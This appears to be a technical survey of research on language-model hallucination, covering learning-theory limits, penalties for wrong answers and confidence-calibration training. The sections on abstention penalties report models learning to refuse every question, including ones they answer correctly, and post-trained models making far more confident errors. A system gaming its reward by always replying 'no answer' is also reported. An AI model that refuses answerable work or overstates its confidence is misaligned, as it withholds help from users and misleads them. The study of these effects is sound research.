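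A model that always abstains and a model that only repeats its training data both fail at modelling language. The pretraining loss, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$, is infinite if real text includes anything to which the model assigns zero probability. The model that abstains assigns zero probability to every actual answer, and the model that repeats its training data does the same to every sentence not in that data.

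Pretraining also pushes ordinary models towards a small $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a factor slightly above or below 1 and rescaling the total to 1. They show that $\delta$ is the rate at which this changes the training loss. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small adjustment in one direction lowers the loss, and training will tend to make that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

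### A game in which the errors stop

A generator that gives up calibration can escape these bounds, but it might do so by producing very little. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied what a generator can achieve from correct examples alone, with no assumptions about probabilities. They describe a game between an algorithm and an adversary:

1. There is a list of candidate languages, possibly infinite. A language is simply an infinite set of strings. The algorithm can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate.
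2. The adversary secretly chooses one candidate, $K$, and reveals its strings one at a time. The order is up to the adversary, but every string of $K$ must appear eventually.
3. After each step the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown. It gets no feedback.
4. The algorithm succeeds if, from some finite step onwards, all its outputs belong to $K$.

Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that a harder version, in which the algorithm must eventually name $K$, is impossible for most interesting lists. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating from $K$ is possible for every list.

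Arithmetic progressions show the difference. Let the candidates be all evenly spaced sequences of integers that continue upwards forever, with or without a first term. If the adversary reveals 5 and 12, every candidate that contains both also contains 19, 26, 33 and so on, so the algorithm can safely output those. But it may never identify $K$. The adversary can reveal 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the algorithm guesses "all integers from 0", then reveal −1 and continue upwards until it guesses "all integers from −1", and repeat this forever. $K$ is then the set of all integers, and the algorithm has guessed wrong infinitely often.

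For other lists, generating from the first candidate that fits the examples can fail. That candidate may contain $K$ and other strings besides, in which case correct examples will never rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead looks for candidates that fit all the examples and are contained in every earlier candidate that fits them. At step $t$, it generates from the last such candidate among the first $t$ on the list.

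This works because only finitely many candidates come before $K$. Any of these that does not contain all of $K$ is missing some string in $K$, and the adversary must eventually reveal that string, eliminating the candidate. Once all such candidates are eliminated, $K$ meets the condition, and any candidate after $K$ that also meets it must be a subset of $K$.

The algorithm cannot tell when it has reached this point, and in general nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every finite list, there is a number of examples, which depends only on the list, after which an algorithm can make every later output valid. Some infinite lists have such a number too, including the progressions, where two different examples are enough. The outputs may also come from an ever narrower part of $K$. With the progressions, if $K$ contains every integer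 from 5 upwards, then 19, 26, 33 and so on cover only one in seven of them.

### The price in breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) examines whether a generator can avoid invalid text and still cover all valid text. The generator receives random samples instead of strings chosen by an adversary. The paper requires that, with enough samples, the generator can produce every unseen string in $K$ and no other strings. A generator that can produce anything else hallucinates, and one that can't produce all of these strings suffers from mode collapse, meaning it loses part of the variety in its training data.

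They proved that no generator that writes one token at a time can meet this requirement for any list on which naming $K$ is impossible. Their proof shows that if a generator had full coverage, anyone could compare what it can produce with each candidate on more and more strings, until every wrong candidate ahead of $K$ in the list had failed to match. That would identify $K$, which is impossible for such a list.

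An ordinary language model is at one extreme of this trade-off because its softmax makes it cover all valid text and all invalid text too. The theorem implies that removing all the invalid text must also remove some valid text. Kalavasis and colleagues found that allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings does not help, at least if the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

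If the generator also sees negative examples, which are strings labelled as invalid, it can identify $K$ for any countable list and achieve full coverage without errors. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which gives a model examples of what not to write.

Later work found a middle ground by measuring coverage as a share. The strings of $K$ are listed in a fixed order, and coverage is the share of the first thousand, million and so on that the algorithm outputs at some point in the game. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei found an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and still covers half of $K$ by this measure. Half is the best possible, since the adversary can reveal the other half first. This measure is more lenient than the one Kalavasis and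 colleagues used, because it counts everything the algorithm outputs over an endless game, not what it could produce at one moment.

*A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds deadlines, so that a string counts only if the algorithm outputs it in time. Any algorithm that eventually stops making errors then has a worst-case coverage of zero, however generous the deadlines are. The adversary can reveal strings from a small candidate language for so long that a cautious algorithm outputs only strings from that language while the deadlines for the rest of $K$ pass. If the algorithm may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero, it can again cover half of $K$, provided the deadline for the $i$-th string grows faster than any fixed multiple of $i$.

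Panigrahi and colleagues proved that letting an algorithm make errors forever, even at a rate that shrinks toward zero, makes it possible to generate from some collections of languages that are otherwise impossible to generate from. For example, an algorithm that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but after a million steps it has made only 1,000, an error rate of 0.1%. Each of these collections contains too many languages to write as a list. For every error rate above zero, they also found a collection that some algorithm can generate from at that rate but no algorithm can at a lower one.

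These results make the trade-off between errors and coverage precise, but they don't give an error rate for any actual model. They concern games that continue forever against worst-case adversaries, while a business needs correct answers in the short term.

### Is hallucination mathematically inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no training method can eliminate hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalisation. They list all models, at every stage of training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and all questions as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. They then define the correct answer to $s_i$ as one that none of the models $h_0$ to $h_i$ gives. Each model $h_k$ is therefore wrong on $s_k$ and on all of the infinitely many questions after it.

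The proof is valid, but it uses a truth constructed to contradict the models, and ordinary facts such as Adam Kalai's birthday are not chosen that way. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but users need much less than that. Xu and colleagues also give more natural examples, such as listing every string of length $n$ over two letters. The list doubles with each extra letter, so no model that has to finish in polynomial time can write it out, although it could still reply that the list is too long.

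Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice, because the total probability of users asking any of an infinite set of questions can be very small. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but it gives only about one wrong answer per million questions asked.

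They prove that, for any set of correct answers and any distribution of questions, enough correct training examples from that distribution bring the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level, with a probability as close to certainty as desired. They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not a law of computability.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a program that memorises its training answers and returns an empty string for any other question, so it needs to have seen almost every question users are likely to ask. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ strings of 20 characters. They acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and show that no algorithm can do much better without assumptions about the structure of language.

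The reply defeats the computability argument but does not contradict Kalai and Vempala's bound. The memorising program fails on questions absent from its training data, and the Good-Turing estimate measures what share of questions those are. The share becomes negligible with enough data, but it may be 20% for birthdays with the data developers have. These missing facts explain much more about the errors users see than diagonalisation does.

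### Models that abstain, retrieve documents or learn from feedback

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A post-trained model could answer the 80% of birthday questions that it can and reply "I don't know" to the rest. It would have an error rate of zero and a $\delta$ of 0.2. This $\delta$ means only that the model abstains more often than the people who wrote its training text, and its stated confidence could still be perfectly accurate. The theorems do not rule out such a model, and Kalai and colleagues largely blame its absence on tests that give no credit for abstaining.

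Retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before it answers, can give a model information about the truth from outside its training examples. Xu and colleagues accept that their main theorem does not apply to such a model. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no clear statistical reason for errors about a document the model has been given, because a check against the document can catch them. If the shop's assistant has the refund policy in its prompt and still promises a refund on day 45, missing training data does not explain the error. But if a search finds nothing, a model trained to guess may still guess, and retrieval does not help with miscounting letters.

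Further training is the least settled case. The bounds for calibrated models no longer imply that a post-trained model must err, but no theorem here gives a useful upper bound on its errors. The result on negative examples assumes an unlimited supply of correct labels. Kalai and Vempala leave open how to turn a calibrated base model into a factual one. They suggest that the model may first have to separate arbitrary facts from systematic ones, since it should be free to write a new, true inequality but not the title of a nonexistent book.

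## Can penalties for wrong answers teach a model when not to answer?

Penalties can teach a model to abstain to some extent. Researchers who subtracted points for wrong answers during reinforcement learning cut error rates by about half, but the models usually gave fewer correct answers too. Under certain conditions, the same scoring trains a model to refuse questions it can answer.

### Why guessing pays

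Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses instead of abstaining scores higher on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric an abstention could still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

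Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also usually treats an abstention like a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with such a reward. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, the model's abstention rate fell from 7.7% before this training to 0.2% afterwards.

### Errors that look certain

Post-training can also make wrong answers look more certain. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if confidence was at least 95%. Each base model made between 38 and 104 confident errors. The post-trained versions each made between 560 and 2,061, 10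 to 35 times as many as their base models.

Such errors can get past a filter that relies on confidence. If a filter accepts only answers with at least 95% confidence, about 4% of the accepted answers from the base version of Mistral-7B are wrong, compared with about 25% from the post-trained version. Asking again often fails to expose the error, because the post-trained models repeated the same false name in 68% of these cases.

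The post-trained models clearly make more confident errors than the base models, but the size of the increase is uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, the paper reports a ratio of 35 in its main comparison and 10 in another. Part of the increase also comes from the chat format, the standard layout that software wraps around a user's message. Without it, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. But removing it eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B and about 85% for LLaMA-3-8B, which casts doubt on Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the weights explain most of the increase.

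They trace the effect of the weights partly to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, DPO minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the model has shifted towards the better answer and away from the worse one since training began. The loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training always pushes for a wider gap. A model that doesn't know the fact in question can still lower the loss by making its token scores more extreme.

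Huang and colleagues propose capping this gap. Once $\beta\Delta$ exceeds the cap, they replace it with the cap's value, so the pair has no further effect on training. The cap is 3.8 where the original model was certain and falls to about 1.4 where it was completely uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 1,559 confident errors with the cap and 2,409 without it, a reduction of 35%.

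But the reduction was only 2.4% after a single pass, so most of the benefit comes from unusually long training. Even the best result with the cap was 1,480 confident errors, compared with fewer than 100 for the base model. The cap stops a model from becoming ever more certain, but it doesn't encourage it to abstain.

### The answering threshold

A penalty does give it one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability $q$ of being right, answering is worth

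$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

on average. This is positive only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 3$, the threshold is 0.75. If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, its expected score for answering is $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$, so it should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = +0.2$, so it should answer. With $\lambda = 0$, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

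High thresholds require large penalties. A threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. If the shop in the earlier example wants its assistant to answer only when it is 99.9% sure, the penalty has to be 999, so one wrong refund answer cancels out 999 right ones.

A model that perfectly followed the rule of answering only when its chance of being right met the threshold would be right on at least that share of the questions it answered. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) stresses that this is ideal behaviour, not a guarantee. A trained model may misjudge its chances of being right or fail to follow the rule.

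The reward for abstaining also matters. *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) studied systems that look up answers in a database of linked facts. It reports that a system learned to reply "no answer" to every question when that reply could earn as much as a correct answer. The paper therefore proposed the same three-way scoring, with a neutral reward for abstaining and a negative one for errors.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold $t$ and the matching penalty, $t/(1-t)$, in each question. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Some national exams have long told candidates about such penalties. If models responded to this information as candidates do, they would need no special training.

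*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by telling them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. Most did not respond to the penalty. When the penalty is 100 points, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. DeepSeek-V3 wrote in its reasoning about one arithmetic problem that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and then gave a wrong number. On graduate-level science questions, some models did respond to the penalty, and GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

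### What training with penalties has achieved

Wei and colleagues put the penalty into the training reward. They used $\lambda = 1$, which sets the threshold at 50%, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG. Another language model graded the test answers. The results for Llama, which could consult retrieved documents, were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
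| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstention scored like an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Penalty of 1, abstention worth 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with right-or-wrong scoring, the penalty reduced the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points. The model mostly abstained where it should have. On difficult questions that almost no method got right, it abstained 84.5% of the time. But about a quarter of the answers it did give were still wrong.

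Without retrieved documents, coverage fell much more. Qwen's wrong answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7% of questions and its correct answers from 30.6% to 24.9%, so it answered only about a third of the time.

The learned behaviour carried over to other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama got 84.6% right after penalty training and abstained on 2.7%. Wei and colleagues compared this with an older method, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. The model trained that way abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems and got 2.4% right.

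Mohamadi and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and trained a separate model for each value. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation. In one test, Qwen3.5-4B answered 2,538 competition maths problems:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
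| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer nearly halves the errors and lowers the share of questions answered correctly by less than one percentage point. But raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses almost eight correct answers for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile if an error does as much harm as ten correct answers do good. Even the most cautious model gets about one in 24 of its answers wrong.

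These figures may slightly overstate the models' performance, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which version of each model to report. A model that abstains once may also answer when asked again. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 19.5% of puzzles at the first attempt. When the researchers repeated each question up to 64 times until they got an answer, abstentions fell to 0.5% and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but errors also rose, from about 3% to about 7%. A customer who repeats a question until the assistant answers will therefore see more errors.

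### One model for every threshold

Training one model per penalty is impractical if each user wants a different threshold for answering. Mohamadi et al. tried to train a single model to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. He et al. argue that similar failures in earlier work came from the training algorithm.

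The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Wei and colleagues also used. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ responses. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response, which determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation, called group normalisation, can erase the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose a group contains four abstentions and four wrong answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the rewards are 0 and −1, the mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of −1. With $\lambda = 9$, the mean is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so each wrong answer again gets −1. The same happens in every group with only two different rewards. The penalty's size affects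 the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

They therefore left out the division. The user states a target accuracy $p$ in the prompt, and the penalty is $p/(1-p)$. This penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a few questions with high targets could dominate training. To prevent this, they gradually introduced a scaling factor that shrinks all rewards for high targets. The factor does not move the threshold, because it scales the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one equally.

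The trained models responded to the target. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 raised its average abstention rate on eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of 90%.

A 30-billion-parameter version came much closer. Over all questions pooled together, its accuracy fell below the target by only 0.1 percentage points on average. But on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, the average shortfall was 36.8 points. The model got 8.3% of these questions right when it had to answer them all. If its accuracy had stayed at 8.3% for every target, the average shortfall would have been 37.5 points, so abstaining hardly improved the accuracy of the answers it gave. The method works best where the model can tell which questions it is likely to get right. He and colleagues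 note that errors on such knowledge tests more often come from missing facts, which setting a target can do less to control.

### How a model can learn to refuse everything

A penalty for wrong answers can be correct in theory and still train the wrong behaviour. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained with penalties can drift towards refusing every question, including those it would almost certainly get right.

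Suppose $\lambda = 3$ and the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the training questions and a 20% chance on the other half. Answering an easy question scores +0.6 on average, and answering a hard one scores −2.2. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which averages 0.3 points per question over the whole set. Answering everything averages −0.8.

Training adjusts a score $v$ for each question, and the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$. The expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m(q)$, so the gradient, which tells training how to change $v$, is

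$$\sigma'(v)\,m(q), \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v)).$$

The factor $\sigma'(v)$ is the probability of answering multiplied by the probability of abstaining. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times, which leaves almost no answers to learn from.

At first the hard questions dominate training, because answering them loses more than answering the easy ones gains. If the same parameters control the tendency to answer both kinds, training lowers it for both, and the model may have stopped answering the easy questions by the time it stops answering the hard ones. The gradient from the easy questions still points towards answering, but it is now so small that the model takes an extremely long time to start answering them again.

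Most developers would expect the KL penalty to prevent this, since it holds the model close to its reference version, which answered most questions. Che and colleagues show that its pull on $v$ is

$$\beta\,\sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0),$$

where $v_0$ is the reference model's score. The same factor appears again, so the pull fades together with the reward gradient. The reason is that this KL divergence averages over what the trained model produces. If the model hardly ever answers, the answers it has lost hardly count.

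The total KL penalty for refusing everything is also limited. If the reference model answers 88% of questions, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the top of the range that Che and colleagues call typical, the penalty is about 0.11 points. The reference model in the example loses about 0.7 points per question, so refusing everything scores better than continuing to behave like the reference model. A KL divergence measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the model stopped answering, so the model would keep answering at least occasionally.

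The collapse requires three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it in the models that the theory covers:

1. Answering every training question loses points on average.
2. The decisions on different questions depend on a shared, limited signal of confidence. If training could adjust each question separately, the easy questions would settle on answering and the hard ones on abstaining, provided the KL penalty was weak.
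3. The model chooses whether to abstain while it is training.

In the example, the average reward rises from about −0.7 towards zero as the model stops answering. Under the theorem's further technical conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the training time. A developer who watches only the reward would therefore miss the problem, and also needs to monitor coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

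### Group normalisation moves the threshold to one half

Group normalisation adds a different error once answers become rare. Suppose a group of 16 responses contains 15 abstentions and one answer. If the answer is right, its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If it is wrong, its advantage is −3.9, whether the penalty was 1, 3 or 100. On average, training then pushes the model towards answering whenever

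$$q\sqrt{15} - (1-q)\sqrt{15} > 0,$$

which means whenever $q$ is above one half. The intended threshold of 75% has disappeared. A question with a 60% chance of success should lead to an abstention, since answering it is worth −0.6, but training now encourages the model to answer it.

For such a question, the two effects oppose each other. While answers are common, training makes them rarer, and the size of the penalty still matters. Once answers are much rarer than one per group, training makes them more common again. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate settles on the order of $1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. The developer's choice of group size, rather than the penalty, then controls how often the model answers these questions.

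Some training systems discard groups in which every response has the same reward and sample new ones until the rewards vary, but this doesn't help either. Che and colleagues prove that resampling doesn't change the expected push from the reward per response generated, so the collapse takes fewer training steps but the same amount of computing.

### The collapse in trained models

Che and colleagues first tested the theory by training only four parameters on top of a frozen model. The measurements matched the predictions closely. For example, the answer rate at which normalisation begins to erase the penalty was predicted to fall by a factor of 4 when the group grew from 64 to 256 responses, and fell by a factor of 3.8.

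They then trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The mix of easy and hard questions made answering everything a losing strategy. The model had to begin with one of two tokens, one to start an answer and the other to refuse. To rule out normalisation as the cause of the collapse, they used a training method without it.

The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to less than 1%. By step 8,000 it was at most one in 50,000. This happened in all three runs. The model could still answer correctly, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to respond.

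A control run showed that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. When the researchers removed that signal and kept everything else the same, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1. As the theory predicts, the measured reward gradient in the collapsed model was zero, and the gradient from the KL penalty was below one part in a billion.

A larger model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps, even though it initially abstained on only about half of the questions it could answer. It began answering again after roughly 6,000 steps. By the end of training, the median probability of answering was back to 1, but the mean was only 0.65, so many questions remained unanswered. This was a single run, and few developers would train a model for thousands of steps in the hope that it starts answering again.

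These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it does in practice. Che and colleagues built the training mixture to produce it. Both models come from the same family, the questions have short answers, and the forced choice at the first token is artificial. The researchers did not test refusals in free text. Their strongest theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, including the ones they trained, because the same weights produce both answers and refusals.

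### Why the successful runs did not collapse

Che and colleagues consider their result consistent with the success of Wei and colleagues, who trained with $\lambda = 1$. The correct threshold for that value is already one half, so group normalisation could not move it. Che and colleagues also suggest that the training questions may have been easy enough to make answering every one worthwhile, particularly with retrieved documents.

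The figures for Llama with retrieval support this explanation. Before training, it got 48.8% of the test questions right and 43.5% wrong, a small net gain at a penalty of 1. The explanation fits Qwen without retrieval less well. It began with 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, a clear net loss, but still answered about a third of the questions after training. If its training questions were about as hard as the test questions, something other than easy data prevented a full collapse. Perhaps it could separate easy questions from hard ones better than the theory assumes.

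The results of Mohamadi and colleagues on logic puzzles fit the theory more closely. Their model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and 15% wrong. At those rates, answering every puzzle would still gain slightly with a penalty of 5, but would lose 0.7 points per puzzle with a penalty of 10 and more than 2 points with a penalty of 20. The models trained with penalties of up to 5 learned to abstain selectively. The model with a penalty of 10 at one stage abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but that rate later fell to about 10%. The model with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

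Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to answer. They may be right, but the theory of Che and colleagues also allows for a late escape from collapse. The puzzle runs used no KL penalty, so a weak KL penalty cannot explain the collapse when the penalty for wrong answers was 20, though a vanishing reward gradient could. On the maths problems, a wrong-answer penalty of 10 also made the average reward for answering everything slightly negative, yet that model still answered about two thirds of them. A negative average is therefore a sign that collapse is a risk, but it does not prove that one will follow.

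The warning applies to many leading models. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 test of factual knowledge on which at least 33 of just over 36 leading models would have lost points overall with a penalty of only 1. The danger is greatest when a developer wants very high reliability, because with a penalty of 999, any model that is right less than 99.9% of the time loses points overall by answering every question. Che and colleagues therefore recommend that the developer have the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, and apply the threshold only afterwards.

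## Can a model be trained to say how likely it is to be right?

A model can learn to give fairly accurate probabilities that its short answers are right, at least for questions like those it trained on. In the best experiment, the stated probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on familiar questions and about 21 points on unfamiliar ones. Che and colleagues recommend this kind of training. It removes the option to refuse, which models can learn to overuse when wrong answers are penalized, but a badly designed reward can still cause a similar failure.

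### Why honesty pays

The usual right-or-wrong reward ignores how confident the model is. To train its confidence as well, developers need a scoring rule, which takes the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$ (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and returns a loss. The rule is proper if the expected loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true probability $p$ that the answer is right.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared error $(q-a)^2$, and its average is

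$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on the number the model reports. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only if $q = p$. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Under the absolute error $|q-a|$, for example, a model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.48 on average if it reports 0.6, but only 0.40 if it reports 1.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

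$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the reward works out as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model honestly reports that confidence, it earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, where $p(1-p)$ is the expected Brier penalty. This reward rises with $p$, so any answer with some chance of being right earns more than a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0, which has a perfect Brier score but earns 0 in total.

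RLCR is closely related to the penalties of $t/(1-t)$ in the previous section, which set the answering threshold at $t$. Suppose a model takes such a test at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1 and answers whenever its stated confidence is above $t$. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that a weighted average of the scores rewards both honesty and effort, for any positive weights that keep the average finite. With the weight $2(1-t)$, the result is exactly RLCR:

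$$\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-q)^2, \qquad -\int_0^q 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -q^2.$$

This weight shrinks to zero as $t$ approaches 1, so the thresholds that matter for near-perfect reliability hardly affect the score. If a model has a 99% chance of being right and claims 99.9%, it loses less than 0.0001 points on average, but the shop would expect 10 wrong refund answers a month and get 100.

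### The HotpotQA experiment

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer combines facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. These included both of the necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the text often didn't contain enough information to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers trained it with GRPO but did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that can distort penalties.

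They measured calibration mainly by the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, they sorted the answers into ten bins by stated confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 35 right, and gives another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right. The first bin is off by 0.2 and the second by nothing, so the ECE is 0.1.

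The familiar test consisted of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with both paragraphs needed to answer it. The new data came from six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, graduate-level science and two levels of mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
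| Right-or-wrong reward, classifier added | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced the expected calibration error on familiar questions from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, well within the margin of error of about 3 points.

Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers asked the ordinarily trained model to write the same kind of analysis before stating its confidence, its ECE fell only to 0.34. Skipping the analysis raised the RLCR model's ECE to 0.09 but shortened its replies from 249 tokens to 113.

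### Trained in or added on?

The classifier in the table is the natural alternative to RLCR because it adds confidence estimates after training. It is a second model, with 7 billion parameters, that uses the question and the finished answer to estimate the chance that the answer is right. RLCR had the lower ECE on both familiar data (0.03 against 0.07) and new data (0.21 against 0.24).

However, RLCR's lead on new data depends on a single dataset. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, RLCR had an ECE of 0.34 and the classifier 0.64. Without SimpleQA, the classifier's average would be slightly better, at about 0.16 against 0.18. The classifier did much better than RLCR on school mathematics (0.07 against 0.20) and common sense (0.18 against 0.30).

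RLCR has a clearer advantage in telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On new data, RLCR averaged 0.68 and the classifier 0.58, and RLCR scored higher on all six datasets.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with models trained on mathematics. The table shows its ECE figures below those of Damani and colleagues. Damani and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier, and the figures here are for the better one in each case.

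| Model and training data | Familiar: trained in | Familiar: added on | New: trained in | New: added on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (repeat) | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
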